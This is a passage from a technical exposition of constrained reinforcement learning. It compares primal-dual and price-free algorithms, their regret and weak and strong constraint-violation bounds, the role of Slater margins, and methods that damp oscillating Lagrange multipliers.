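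No term on the right-hand side contains $1/\xi$. When the margin $\xi$ is small, the Lagrange multiplier can grow larger and moves in larger steps, so it responds more strongly to constraint violations. This stronger response limits the violations but lowers the agent's reward.

The theorem of Zhan and colleagues does have a term $H/\xi$ in its violation bound, in addition to $H^2$. The step size of the price accounts for it. They use $\alpha=1/\sqrt K$, with which the price learner's bound becomes

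$$\frac{\Lambda^2}{2\alpha}+\frac{\alpha H^2K}{2}=\Big(\frac{2H^2}{\xi^2}+\frac{H^2}{2}\Big)\sqrt K.$$

Multiplying this by $\xi/H$ gives $(2H/\xi+H\xi/2)\sqrt K$. If the step size is proportional to the cap, as in the algorithm above, the multiplier can cross its whole range in the same number of updates whatever the cap is, and the term shrinks to $2H\sqrt K$. This choice requires no extra knowledge, because the agent already needs the margin to set the cap.

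The bound on the Lagrange multiplier depends on the margin relative to the horizon. A margin of 1 is large when an episode has five steps but very small when it has a thousand. Zhou and colleagues scale rewards and utilities so that neither can total more than 1, and on that scale the optimal multiplier is at most 1 divided by the margin.

### The bounds in numbers

This example uses $H=5$, $\xi=1$ and $d=10$, which gives a cap of 10. As in the robot example, there are a million candidate functions and 1,000 policies, and $\delta=0.05$, so the bounds hold with probability at least 85%. The theory does not specify the constant $C$ in the residual bound, so the figures below use $C=1$.

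For $K$ around 26,000, the regret bound is about $812\sqrt K$. The estimation error contributes 678 of the 812, Hedge 102, the price 25 and the random draws 7. Regret can never exceed $HK=5K$, so the bound is informative only once $\sqrt K$ exceeds about 163, which takes roughly 26,000 episodes.

The violation bound takes more episodes to become informative. It contains slightly more than twice the estimation error and comes to about $1{,}560\sqrt K$, so it falls below $5K$ after roughly 98,000 episodes. Repeating the calculation with smaller margins gives the following results.

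| Margin $\xi$ | Cap $\Lambda$ | Episodes until the regret bound is below $HK$ | Episodes until the violation bound is below $HK$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 143,000 | 82,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 6.3 million | 81,000 |

Cutting the margin from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of episodes needed for an informative regret bound by about 240. The same change slightly improves the violation bound, because the reward error contributes less to it.

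An agent that plays the highest-scoring policy instead of running Hedge avoids the Hedge and sampling terms. For $\xi=1$ this lowers the first entry only from 26,000 to about 20,000, because estimation accounts for most of it. For $\xi=0.1$ the reduction is much larger, from 143,000 to about 35,000.

Beating the trivial bound is a low standard. The bounds guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 per episode, 2% of the largest possible reward, only after about 80 million episodes, and an average overrun of at most 0.1 only after about 300 million. A realistic value of $C$ would be several times larger, which would raise the episode counts by nearly the same factor where estimation dominates. These are worst-case guarantees, and an actual agent may learn far sooner.

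After the run, the agent can store all $K$ policies and draw one at random before each new episode. The expected reward of this mixture is within $\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$ of the optimum, and its expected cost exceeds the budget by at most $\mathrm{Violation}_{\text{weak}}(K)/K$. Zhan and colleagues describe the result as a near-optimal policy sampled from the list. But the guarantee applies only to the mixture, so a robot that draws one policy and keeps it may take the fast route in every later episode.

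### Which assumption each step uses

The derivation uses its assumptions at different points, and some of them matter for only one of the two bounds.

| Step | What it provides | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence sets | True Q-functions stay in their sets | Realizability for every policy in $\Pi$ and both signals; fixed environment; finite or coverable classes |
| Score of the best mixture | A score of at least $V^{p^*}_r$ | Some policy meets the budget; the price is never negative |
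| Hedge | Total score close to that of $p^*$ | Finite $\Pi$; bounded scores, which requires a price cap |
| Price update | Any fixed price can replace $\lambda_k$ | Bounded costs; price kept in $[0,\Lambda]$ |
| Random draws | Drawn policies close to their mixtures in total | A fresh draw from $p_k$ in every episode |
| Estimation errors | $E_r$ and $E_c$ of order $H\sqrt{d\beta K}$ | Bellman completeness; a small dimension $d$ |
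| Lower bound on regret | $\mathrm{Regret}(K)\ge-\lambda^*U$ | Strong duality with a finite optimal price; the same optimum in every episode |
| Division by $\Lambda-\lambda^*$ | The violation bound | Slater's condition with a known margin |

Only the last two rows involve duality, and the regret bound uses neither of them. The regret bound holds for any cap, even $\Lambda=0$, where the agent maximises reward and ignores the budget. Turning low regret into a guarantee about cost requires strong duality and Slater's condition.

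The last two rows also have different requirements. Strong duality for mixtures over a finite $\Pi$ needs no margin, just as in the average-reward problems of Yu and colleagues, so regret is at least $-\lambda^*U$ even without one. Without a margin, however, the designer cannot compute an upper bound on $\lambda^*$ in advance, and so cannot be sure that the chosen cap is high enough. Overstating the margin carries the same risk because it lowers the cap, possibly below $\lambda^*$. Understating it is safe but raises the regret bound.

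## What happens when the duality assumptions fail?

The violation bound relies on a known Slater margin and on strong duality with the same optimum in every episode. In practice, the budget may be so tight that no policy satisfies the constraint strictly, or the designer may not know the margin. Rewards may change between episodes, or the agent may have to act indefinitely without a reset. Each of these conditions breaks a different step of the proof.

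### No room to spare

Suppose the delivery robot has only its two routes, and its operator lowers the limit to 0.1 near-collisions per trip. The robot can then comply only by always taking the slow route, which exactly meets the limit.

The inequality $\mathrm{Regret}(K)+\lambda U\le B(\lambda)$ still holds for any cap $\Lambda$, because its proof needs only some mixture within the budget. But the designer can no longer compute a cap that is sure to exceed $\lambda^*$, which leaves only the weaker bound that follows from $\mathrm{Regret}(K)\ge-HK$:

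$$U\;\le\;\frac{B(\Lambda)}{\Lambda}+\frac{HK}{\Lambda}.$$

Since $B(\Lambda)$ grows like $(1+\Lambda)\sqrt K$, the term $B(\Lambda)/\Lambda$ is of order $\sqrt K$ for any cap $\Lambda$ above 1. A higher cap shrinks $HK/\Lambda$ but raises the regret bound, which is of order $\Lambda\sqrt K$. Setting $\Lambda=K^{1/4}$ balances the two, and both regret and violation are then of order $K^{3/4}$.

The slower rate hurts regret more than violation. In the earlier numerical example with $H=5$ and $d=10$, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.1 now takes about 740 million episodes, compared with 80 million for a known margin of 1. Guaranteeing an average violation of at most 0.1 takes about 190 million episodes, down from 300 million with the known margin, because the new bound no longer doubles the cost error. The known margin gives the better violation bound only after about 1.3 billion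 episodes.

For a finite $\Pi$, an optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ exists even if no policy satisfies the constraint strictly. Once $K^{1/4}$ exceeds $2\lambda^*$, we can again divide by $\Lambda-\lambda^*$, and the violation bound improves to order $\sqrt K$. The designer cannot tell when this happens. For example, if the budget is zero, one policy has reward 0 and cost 0, and another has reward 1 and cost 0.001, then $\lambda^*=1{,}000$ and the improvement starts after 16 trillion episodes.

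### Doing without a price

An agent that has confidence sets for every policy in a finite $\Pi$ can avoid the difficulty altogether. Before each episode it solves

$$\max_{p}\ \overline V^k_r(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline V^k_c(p)\le b,$$

where $p$ ranges over the mixtures. The best mixture $p^*$ satisfies this optimistic constraint, so the agent's choice $p_k$ has an optimistic reward of at least $V^{p^*}_r$. Regret is therefore at most $E_r$ and violation at most $E_c$, apart from the randomness of the draws. Both are of order $\sqrt K$, and neither bound contains a margin or a price. The extra computation is small, because the agent scores every policy anyway and some optimal mixture uses at most two of them. A price becomes useful when $\Pi$ is too large to list, or when the agent does not know the current rewards in advance.

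In the tabular case, this reasoning underlies OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that solves a linear programme in every episode. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) extends it to rewards that change arbitrarily. After each episode, the agent moves its occupancy measure slightly towards higher reward, then projects the result onto the set of measures whose optimistic costs respect the budget. With high probability, this set always contains every measure that truly respects the budget, so the agent never rules out the benchmark. When costs come from a fixed distribution, regret and violation both grow like $\sqrt K$, even if underruns in some episodes cannot offset overruns in others.

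This method requires a tabular MDP. The projection has one variable for each state, action and next state, and the regret bound is of order $HS^2\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ counts a state once for every step at which the agent can visit it. With 100 states and two actions, this is smaller than the trivial bound $HK$ only after more than three trillion episodes. In *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Roy and Das (2026) reduce the computation to one Euclidean projection per episode and also obtain $\sqrt K$ bounds without Slater's condition.

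### A small or unknown margin

With the cap $2H/\xi$, the regret bound contains a term of order $(H^2/\xi)\sqrt K$. If the designer knows that the margin $\xi$ is tiny, a better cap is the smaller of $2H/\xi$ and $K^{1/4}$. The regret then grows like the smaller of $\sqrt K/\xi$ and $K^{3/4}$. For $H=5$ and 100 million episodes, $K^{1/4}$ is the smaller cap when the margin is below 0.1. Stradi and colleagues report a similar pair of rates for an earlier primal-dual algorithm, with $1/\xi^2$ in place of $1/\xi$.

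If the margin is unknown, the agent can measure it. For $K_0$ episodes it ignores reward, plays the policy with the lowest plausible cost, and records the average cost per episode, $\hat c$. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mixture of the policies it played meets the budget with a margin of at least

$$b-\hat c-H\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2K_0}}.$$

If the robot, with its original limit of 0.3, makes 1,000 trips by the slow route and has 100 near-collisions, it can rely on a margin of 0.12 at $\delta=0.05$. The route's true margin is 0.2. Measuring the margin adds at most $HK_0$ to the regret, and $K_0$ has to be of order $1/\xi^2$, however long the run lasts afterwards.

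An agent that plays the highest-scoring policy instead of running Hedge does not need to know the margin at all, because its price limits itself. Let $g_k$ now be the estimated overrun of the policy $\pi^k$. The Slater policy $\bar\pi$ has a score of at least $\lambda_k\xi$, and the agent's choice scores at least as high, so

$$H-\lambda_kg_k\;\ge\;\widehat L^k(\pi^k,\lambda_k)\;\ge\;\widehat L^k(\bar\pi,\lambda_k)\;\ge\;\lambda_k\xi.$$

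Once the price reaches $H/\xi$, the estimated overrun cannot be positive and the price stops rising. Without any cap, it therefore never exceeds $H/\xi+\alpha H$. Each update also raises the price by at least $\alpha g_k$, so the estimated overruns add up to at most $\lambda_{K+1}/\alpha$. For $\alpha=1/\sqrt K$ this gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\le E_r+\frac{H^2\sqrt K}{2},\qquad \mathrm{Violation}_{\text{weak}}(K)\le E_c+\frac{H\sqrt K}{\xi}+H.$$

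The proof uses the margin but not strong duality, and the algorithm does not use the margin. The factor $1/\xi$ appears in the violation bound rather than in the regret bound, where it appears for Hedge.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reach a similar goal with much less computation. Their algorithm, Triple-Q, updates tables of Q-values directly and never estimates transition probabilities. It increases the dual variable after constraint violations, much as a queue grows when jobs arrive, and updates it only once every $K^{0.6}$ episodes so that the Q-values have time to adjust. It also tightens the constraint by an amount $\varepsilon$ that shrinks like $K^{-1/5}$.

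Tightening the constraint by $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss in reward small only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the margin $\xi$. A mixture that plays the Slater policy with probability $\varepsilon/\xi$ and the optimal policy otherwise meets the tighter constraint and loses at most $H\varepsilon/\xi$ in reward. Over $K$ episodes this loss is of order $K^{4/5}/\xi$, which is also the order of the regret bound. Tightening makes the expected total overrun zero or less once $K$ is large enough.

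The theorem requires the number of episodes $K$ to be large enough that $\varepsilon\le\xi/2$ and $K\ge e^{1/\xi}$. With the theorem's constants, the first condition takes more than $10^{42}$ episodes even for two states, two actions, two steps and a margin of 1. The agent doesn't need to know the margin $\xi$, but the designer needs it to tell whether the guarantee applies to a given run.

### Rewards that change between episodes

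Strong duality gave the lower bound $\mathrm{Regret}(K)\ge-\lambda^*U$ because every episode had the same optimum. Suppose that two policies each use exactly the budget, and that a hidden coin toss before each episode decides which one earns 1 and which earns 0. Either policy alone earns about $K/2$ over $K$ episodes. An agent that guessed right every time would earn $K$, so its regret would be about $-K/2$ with no overrun. The lower bound therefore fails, and the combined inequality no longer prevents an agent from offsetting overruns with such gains.

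*Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* considers the natural fix of comparing each episode with its own optimum. Strong duality holds within each episode, so it again limits how much the agent can gain by violating the constraint. However, the upper bound on regret must then hold against the whole sequence of optima. In the coin example, that sequence earns $K$, while any agent that learns the rewards only after acting earns $K/2$ on average.

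The paper therefore bounds the price itself, by a method called drift analysis. In its setting, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of $m$ known functions with unknown weights. The agent knows the cost function, which stays fixed, and sees the whole reward function after each episode. It runs Hedge over actions and updates the price by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\Big\{0,\ \Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\lambda_k+\alpha\Big(g_k-\frac{H}{\sqrt K}-\frac{2H^2}{K}\Big)\Big\},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{H\sqrt K}.$$

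The update does not cap the dual variable, so the agent does not need to know the margin. Instead, the factor $1-1/K$ and the two subtracted terms pull the dual variable slightly towards zero in every episode. This offsets the change in estimated cost when Hedge changes the policy.

The argument for the best-responding agent doesn't apply here, since Hedge may take many episodes to react to a high price. The analysis instead follows the square of the price. If $\eta$ is the learning rate of Hedge, then

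$$\frac{\lambda_{k+1}^2-\lambda_k^2}{2}\;\le\;-\alpha\xi\lambda_k+C+\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\big(\widetilde D_k-D_{k+1}\big),$$

where $C$ is of order $\alpha H^2$ up to lower-order terms. $D_{k+1}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of the Slater policy from the agent's policy in episode $k+1$, added up over the steps. $\widetilde D_k$ is the same quantity for episode $k$ after the agent has mixed a little of the uniform policy into its own.

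When the dual variable $\lambda_k$ is large, $-\alpha\xi\lambda_k$ outweighs $C$. The agent mixes in every episode to keep every action's probability away from zero. Without mixing, the divergence could be arbitrarily large, and Hedge could take arbitrarily long to return to the Slater policy's actions. Mixing changes the divergences very little, so they still nearly cancel when we sum over episodes. The dual variable therefore stays of order $H^2/\xi$, up to logarithmic factors, which bounds the violation as before.

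Both regret and violation are then of order $\sqrt{m^2H^3K}$, which matches the regret lower bound for unconstrained problems. This holds only when the number of features $m$ is at least of order $H^{7/2}/\xi^2$. With fewer features, another regret term, of order $H^5\sqrt K/\xi^2$, can dominate. Ignoring constants, a problem with $H=5$ steps needs about 280 features at a margin of $\xi=1$ and about 28,000 at $\xi=0.1$.

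In a linear CMDP, frequent mixing loosens the bounds because the proof requires counting every policy the agent might reach. Yu and colleagues, whose dual update the linear mixture algorithm adapts, therefore mix only once every $K^{3/4}$ episodes. Mixing less often lets the dual variable grow larger, so their agent must update it in smaller steps, and the bounds on regret and violation are both of order $K^{3/4}$. The linear mixture algorithm avoids this trade-off because its proof does not require counting policies.

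### Constraints that change between episodes

When costs also change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear if the benchmark has to respect the budget only on average over the run. Stradi and colleagues cite Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) for this result.

A one-step problem with a budget of 0.5 per episode shows why. In the first half of the $K$ episodes, action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.5. In the second half, both rewards are 0. Suppose the agent chooses A in a fraction $x$ of the first-half episodes. If A has no cost in the second half, always choosing A meets the budget on average, so the agent's regret is $(1-x)K/2$. If both actions cost 0.5 in the second half instead, the agent cannot offset the excess cost from the first half, and its violation is $xK/4$. The agent must choose $x$ before it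 can tell which case applies, and no value of $x$ makes both regret and violation small.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, restrict the benchmark to policies that respect the budget in every episode. This rules out A in the example, and an agent that always chooses B has no regret. Their tabular algorithm obtains $\sqrt K$ bounds on regret and strong violation without Slater's condition, but when costs are adversarial, the agent must see the entire cost function after each episode. The algorithm's penalty grows exponentially with the total of past overruns, and underruns never reduce it. Roy and Das obtain the same rates when the agent sees only the losses and costs along its path. The impossibility result implies that their benchmark must also be restricted in some way.

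Stradi and colleagues instead lower the reward the agent has to match. Suppose some policy keeps every step's cost below its share of the budget by at least $\rho$ in every episode, and no step exceeds its share by more than 1. A mixture that follows this policy with probability $1/(1+\rho)$ and any other policy with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ then respects the budget, because its expected excess cost per step is at most $-\rho/(1+\rho)+\rho/(1+\rho)=0$. The agent's target is a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward obtainable without any constraint, and its shortfall from that target grows like $\sqrt K$. The target is a fifth of the unconstrained reward when $\rho=0.25$ and zero when $\rho=0$, in which case only the violation bound is useful.

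### Acting forever

An agent that never resets can try to maximize its long-run average reward while keeping its long-run average cost within the budget. How hard this is depends on which states the agent can return to. In a *weakly communicating* model, the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. A stationary policy, which follows the same rule each time the agent visits a state, may still get stuck in one part of such a model.

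With finitely many states and actions, strong duality still holds, by the proof of Yu and colleagues described earlier, but an optimal stationary policy may not exist, as their two-state example shows. Restated in terms of cost, the example starts the agent in state 1, where staying costs nothing. Staying in state 2 earns a reward of 1 and costs 1, and moving between the states earns nothing and costs 1. The average cost must be at most 1/2.

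Ideally the agent would spend half its time in each room and almost never move. A stationary policy that leaves room 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, and leaves room 2 just often enough to meet the budget, earns $1/2-\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ brings this value closer to 1/2, but at $\varepsilon=0$ the agent never leaves room 1 and earns nothing.

For learning, Yu and colleagues assume that an optimal stationary policy exists and has the same average reward and cost from every starting state, which excludes the two rooms. The agent must also know the margin and two spans, which measure how much the starting state affects that policy's total reward and total cost. Under these assumptions, their algorithm for linear models, published in May 2026, has regret and violation of order at most $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. The best earlier bound for an efficient algorithm was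 of order $T^{3/4}$.

The $T^{2/3}$ rate comes from cutting the run into blocks of $H$ steps and planning each block as a separate episode. Treating the end of a block as the end of the run adds a roughly constant error per block, or order $T/H$ in total. The dual variable is updated once per block, and its learning error is of order $H\sqrt{T/H}=\sqrt{HT}$. Longer blocks reduce the planning error but increase the learning error, and the two balance at $H=T^{1/3}$.

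To reach $\sqrt T$, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, from September 2026, removes the separate price update. The algorithm adds the accumulated overrun $z$ to the state and gives the agent the reward $r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z')$, where $z'$ is the overrun after the action and

$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0,&z\le0,\\ \Lambda z^2/(2W),&0<z\le W,\\ \Lambda(z-W/2),&z>W,\end{cases}\qquad W=\sqrt T.$$

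The slope of $\Phi$ acts as the penalty per unit of overrun. It rises in proportion to the accumulated overrun until it reaches the cap $\Lambda=2/\xi$, where the margin $\xi$ is now an average per step. But the reward function on the enlarged state space never changes, so the agent can plan for the higher penalty that follows an overrun. The total loss from using blocks of length $\sqrt T$ is then only of order $\sqrt T$.

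The added terms telescope to $-\Phi(z_{T+1})$, so regret plus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$ is of order $\sqrt T$. The last step still requires strong duality, which keeps regret above roughly $-\lambda^*z_{T+1}$. Since $\Phi(z)$ is at least $\Lambda(z-W/2)$, combining these bounds and dividing by $\Lambda-\lambda^*$ bounds the violation as in the episodic case.

This is the first computationally efficient algorithm with $\sqrt T$ bounds for weakly communicating CMDPs, but it works only in the tabular setting. It requires the assumptions of the $T^{2/3}$ result, and the agent must also know the reward and cost functions to predict how each action changes $z$. The running time is of order $S^2A\,T^{5/2}$, or about $10^{15}S^2A$ operations for a million steps. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ bounds in linear models is still open.

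## Does a small total violation mean that the agent was safe?

A bound on weak violation limits only the net overspending across episodes, so an agent can keep weak violation at zero while exceeding the budget in every other episode. Consider again policy A (reward 1, cost 1) and policy B (reward 0, cost 0), with a budget of 0.5. An agent that alternates between them overspends by 0.5 with A and underspends by 0.5 with B. After $K$ episodes, its regret and weak violation are both zero, but its strong violation is $K/4$.

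How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Tossing a fair coin between A and B causes no strong violation but has the same average cost as alternating, so if harms add up, alternating is no worse than the coin. But a cautious episode cannot always make up for a harmful one. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold may cause irreversible harm.

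From here on, when the agent draws its policy from a mixture $p_k$, we compute strong violation from the mixture's expected cost, $V^{p_k}_c$. If we used the drawn policy's cost instead, even the optimal coin would have a strong violation of about $K/4$.

Unlike a weak bound, a strong bound limits the number of bad episodes. If strong violation is at most $C\sqrt K$, then at most $C\sqrt K/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more, as Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

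### Why the agent's cost oscillates

An agent that always plays the best response to the current price produces the alternating pattern by itself, because it switches policies whenever the price crosses 1. Hedge changes its mixture gradually, but its cost oscillates too.

Let $x$ be the logarithm of A's weight divided by B's, so that A has probability $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The scores of A and B differ by $1-\lambda$. Each episode therefore changes $x$ by $\eta(1-\lambda)$ and the price by $\alpha(p-\tfrac12)$. If the steps are small, we can treat these changes as a continuous motion, and the quantity

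$$E=\alpha\log\cosh\frac{x}{2}+\frac{\eta}{2}(\lambda-1)^2$$

stays constant. The first term changes at the rate $\alpha\eta(p-\tfrac12)(1-\lambda)$, and the second at exactly the opposite rate. Only the fair coin with a price of 1 has $E=0$. An agent that starts anywhere else keeps circling this equilibrium, like a pendulum without friction.

When the combined algorithm runs with $H=1$, a margin of 0.5, a cap of 4 and 10,000 episodes, the Lagrange multiplier swings between 0 and 2, and the probability of A swings between 1/3 and 2/3. Each cycle takes about 930 episodes, and the mixture violates the constraint in half of them. The running total of signed violations never exceeds about 50, because the second half of each cycle cancels the first. Strong violation, which doesn't allow this cancellation, reaches about 550. With a million episodes, the cycles are ten times as long and the swings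 are just as wide, so strong violation grows in proportion to $K$.

Efroni and colleagues believe the weak bounds for their Lagrangian algorithms are due to the algorithms rather than the analysis. They left open whether any algorithm of this kind could have a sublinear strong bound.

The oscillation also means that the last policy can be bad even when the average policy is good. Over a full cycle, the agent's mixtures average to the fair coin, which is optimal. But an operator who stops the run and keeps the last mixture may get an expected cost anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same behaviour in a simulation with two actions, where the policies of a standard primal-dual method keep oscillating. A method has *last-iterate convergence* if the policies themselves approach the optimum, not only their average.

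### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer to the open question in 2024, for tabular problems. They add two terms to the Lagrangian: $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, which rewards randomness, and $\tau\lambda^2/2$, which discourages high prices. With A and B, the changes per episode become

$$\eta(1-\lambda-\tau x)\quad\text{for }x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\alpha\big(p-\tfrac12-\tau\lambda\big)\quad\text{for the price}.$$

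The new terms pull the weights towards equality and the Lagrange multiplier towards zero, so the agent's oscillations shrink over time instead of persisting.

At the point it reaches, $p-\tfrac12=\tau\lambda$, so with $\tau=0.05$ the agent permanently exceeds the budget by about 0.05. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this error but takes longer to damp the oscillation. Müller and colleagues balance these two effects and the errors from exploration, and obtain strong regret and strong violation of order $K^{0.93}$. The theorem requires a Slater policy to exist, but the agent need not know it. Under this bound, halving the average violation takes more than ten thousand times as many episodes.

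Lu and colleagues reach better rates for the last policy when the agent does not have to explore. They also use entropy regularisation, which makes the best policy for each Lagrange multiplier unique, so it changes gradually with the multiplier instead of jumping between tied policies. If the agent nearly solves the regularised problem before each multiplier update, the number of policy-gradient evaluations it needs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. With one policy update per multiplier update and a good initial policy, the number is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ for the method of Müller and colleagues.

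Regularisation has already carried over to general function classes, in the last-policy guarantee of Tran and colleagues.

### Adding a margin that shrinks

A second way to reduce violation is to tighten the budget to $b-\varepsilon_k$ and let $\varepsilon_k$ shrink as the agent learns. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a margin that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$. Over $K$ episodes these margins add up to order $\sqrt K$, which is enough to offset the total overrun and keep the violation below a constant however long the agent runs. This bounds only weak violation, so an agent that alternated between A and B would also satisfy it.

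To keep strong violation small, the margin must exceed the error in each episode, not just in total. FlexDOME, an algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, combines such a margin with entropy regularisation and a regularised Lagrange multiplier. Its strong violation grows only logarithmically with $K$, and its policies converge. Wider margins reduce both violation and reward, and the schedule that balances the two leads to strong regret of order $K^{5/6}$. The algorithm also needs a lower bound on the Slater margin to cap the multiplier.

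FlexDOME is a tabular method, and its margin schedule would be hard to extend to a general value function class because the Bellman residual argument limits how many large errors can occur but not when they occur. A policy that reaches unfamiliar states late in the run may have a large error in an episode for which the schedule allows only a small margin.

### A price that reacts at once

The Lagrange multiplier in the combined algorithm depends on all past overruns, so it stays high long after the agent has returned to the budget. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) remove this dependence by setting the multiplier to zero if the current policy's estimated cost is within the budget and to $(H+1)/\xi$ if it is not.

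The policy learner's rewards now change abruptly between episodes. Stradi and colleagues therefore use a learner that is designed for arbitrarily changing rewards and updates the action probabilities state by state. In the tabular case, they prove that strong regret and strong violation are both of order $\sqrt K$, but the designer must know the margin.

The same idea works for a general value class and a finite $\Pi$, because the bound for Hedge holds for any sequence of bounded scores. Let the agent first compute its mixture $p_k$ and the estimated overrun $g_k$. It then uses the price $\Lambda=2H/\xi$ if $g_k$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so that $\lambda_kg_k=\Lambda[g_k]_+$. The bound for Hedge and the optimism of the scores give

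$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^{p^*}_r-\overline V^k_r(p_k)+\Lambda[g_k]_+\Big)\;\le\;H(1+\Lambda)\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{2}}.$$

Replacing the estimates with true values adds the estimation errors and the randomness of the draws, which are also of order $\sqrt K$. Write $u_k=V^{p_k}_c-b$ for the true overrun and $B'$ for the resulting bound. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^{p^*}_r-V^{p_k}_r+\Lambda[u_k]_+\Big)\;\le\;B'.$$

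By strong duality, a mixture gains at most $\lambda^*[u_k]_+$ in reward by overspending. Each term of the sum is therefore at least $(\Lambda-\lambda^*)[u_k]_+$, which is never negative. With no negative terms, nothing can cancel, and

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}[u_k]_+\;\le\;\frac{B'}{\Lambda-\lambda^*}.$$

The strong regret is at most $B'$ for the same reason. Strong duality bounds every episode separately here, whereas in the combined algorithm it bounded only the sum over all episodes.

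With A and B and the earlier settings, the Lagrange multiplier is now either 0 or 4. The probability of A rises slightly above one half, the multiplier of 4 pushes it back below, and it takes three episodes to return. The probability stays within about 0.003 of one half.

| Rule, with known rewards and costs | Strong violation over 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Best response to a gradually changing price | 2,500 |
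| Hedge with a gradually changing price | 550 |
| Hedge with a price of 0 or 4 | 3 |

Yu and colleagues obtain a strong bound of order $\sqrt K$ for linear CMDPs without a Slater margin. The weight that their policy learner puts on the cost is also zero whenever the estimated cost is within the budget. Otherwise the weight grows exponentially with $z$, the total of the positive estimated overruns minus a small correction for each episode. With $\Phi(z)=e^{\gamma z}-1$ and $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt K$, they show that $\mathrm{Regret}(K)+\Phi(z)$ is at most of order $\sqrt K$.

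Regret cannot fall below $-HK$, so $e^{\gamma z}$ is at most of order $HK$ and $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt K\log(HK)$. Because of the exponential, the trivial bound on regret enters the bound on $z$ only through a logarithm, so the proof no longer needs strong duality.

The method applies Hedge over actions, so with a general value class the set of policies would grow again. Zhou and colleagues also bound strong violation in problems where the agent must learn its features.

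### Solving the constrained problem in every episode

The price-free method of the previous section, which solves for the best mixture under the optimistic estimates in every episode, also gives strong bounds, because

$$V^{p_k}_c-b\;\le\;V^{p_k}_c-\underline V^k_c(p_k).$$

The right-hand side is the estimation error, which is never negative, so it also bounds the positive part of the overrun. Summing over episodes gives a strong violation of order $\sqrt K$, and the same argument applies to strong regret. The linear programmes of Efroni and colleagues have strong bounds in the tabular case for the same reason. Of the methods with strong bounds, this one extends most directly to a general value class because it requires only the confidence sets and the bound on estimation errors.

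For linear CMDPs, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, search for a suitable Lagrange multiplier within each episode rather than adjusting it afterwards. If the agent always chose the better of A and B, its cost would jump from 1 to 0 as the multiplier passed 1, and no multiplier would give a cost of 0.5. Under the softmax from their earlier work, the cost falls continuously and passes through 0.5. With $m$ features, regret and strong violation are both of order $\sqrt{m^3H^4K}$.

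According to *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the amount of computation this algorithm needs is of order $K^H$. With $H = 5$ steps and $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, that is $10^{20}$. If $\Pi$ is finite, the agent can avoid the search by solving for the best mixture directly.

The 2023 method of Müller, Ramponi and colleagues keeps a price but adds a squared penalty, a technique known as the augmented Lagrangian. In each episode the agent maximises

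$$V^p_r-\frac{1}{2\sigma}\Big[\lambda+\sigma\big(V^p_c-b\big)\Big]_+^2,$$

using optimistic estimates of both values, and then sets the price to the number inside the brackets. With A and B, a starting price of 0 and $\sigma=2$, the agent first plays A, which raises the price to 1. The unique best mixture is then the fair coin, and neither the mixture nor the price changes again.

The square makes the problem harder than an ordinary MDP, so the algorithm replaces it with a series of linear approximations and solves each as an ordinary MDP. Its strong bounds are of order $\sqrt K$ for tabular problems.

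The agent must know both a policy that stays strictly under the budget and a lower bound on that policy's margin. It first plays this policy for on the order of $1/\xi^2$ episodes, because the algorithm then plans with a single optimistic model, and without enough data the safe policy might appear to be over budget under that model. Separate confidence sets would avoid this problem, because a policy's lowest plausible cost never exceeds its true cost. A general version might therefore not need the initial phase, though nobody seems to have worked out the rest of the proof.

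Even a strong bound allows an optimistic agent to violate the constraint for a long time at the start, as the robot could on about its first 5,000 crossings of the square.

### Staying within the budget in every episode

To avoid violations altogether, the agent has to be pessimistic about cost. It replaces the lowest plausible cost with the highest,

$$\overline V^k_c(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F^k_c(\pi)}f_1(s_1,\pi),$$

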